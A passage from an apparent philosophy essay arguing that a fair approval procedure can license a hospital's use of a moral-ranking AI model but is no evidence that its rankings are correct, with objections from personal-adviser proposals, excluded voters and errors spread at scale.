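One could argue that a model is ready for a hospital to use if it is consistent, responds to the facts, follows its written policy and has the approval of the people it affects. Legislatures and courts settle moral questions every day without proving that their answers are true, and nobody calibrates the members of a hospital's ethics committee. We accept their decisions, when we do, largely because they follow a fair procedure and we can challenge the result. Anna and Carl might agree on a policy for hospitals while disagreeing about Transplant. The hospital also has to give the next kidney to somebody, so if it won't use the model until someone has established the true theory of fairness, it will have to use another method that is no better established.

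An AI used as a private adviser might need even less validation. Galatolo and colleagues describe proposals by Julian Savulescu, Hannah Maslen and Alberto Giubilini for an AI that helps people live up to their own principles. Each user would supply the standard, so the developer wouldn't have to find the correct one.

But Giubilini and Savulescu themselves accept that some principles have to be off limits, such as causing as much suffering as possible. As Galatolo and colleagues say, whoever decides which principles to exclude takes a moral position. They add that an adviser that only applies a person's existing principles may become an echo chamber and never improve them.

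Public agreement has the same difficulty on a larger scale. A slave-owning society could have approved a model by an overwhelming vote of the people it counted as citizens. It surely should have asked the slaves too, but that is itself a moral judgment. We need more such judgments to decide whether to count the interests of foreigners, animals or people not yet born, who can't vote on the hospital's policy or the chatbot's principles. Even asking everyone may not be enough, since a survey in Gilead would count the approval of women who had been taught to give it.

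A widely used model can also spread its makers' moral mistakes further than any doctor or ethics committee could, by giving the same bad advice to millions of people. Some of those people will later label data for the next model, so agreement between models and people could rise over time even if both were moving away from the truth.

I think these objections show that legitimacy isn't evidence of correctness, but they don't show that it is worthless. A fair procedure can give a hospital permission to use a model, especially if patients can see the policy, appeal against a decision and get the policy changed, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to believe that the model's rankings are right. If the model follows the approved policy in 95% of test cases, the hospital can truthfully tell its patients that, but it shouldn't tell them that the model is 95% accurate about who ought to get a kidney.
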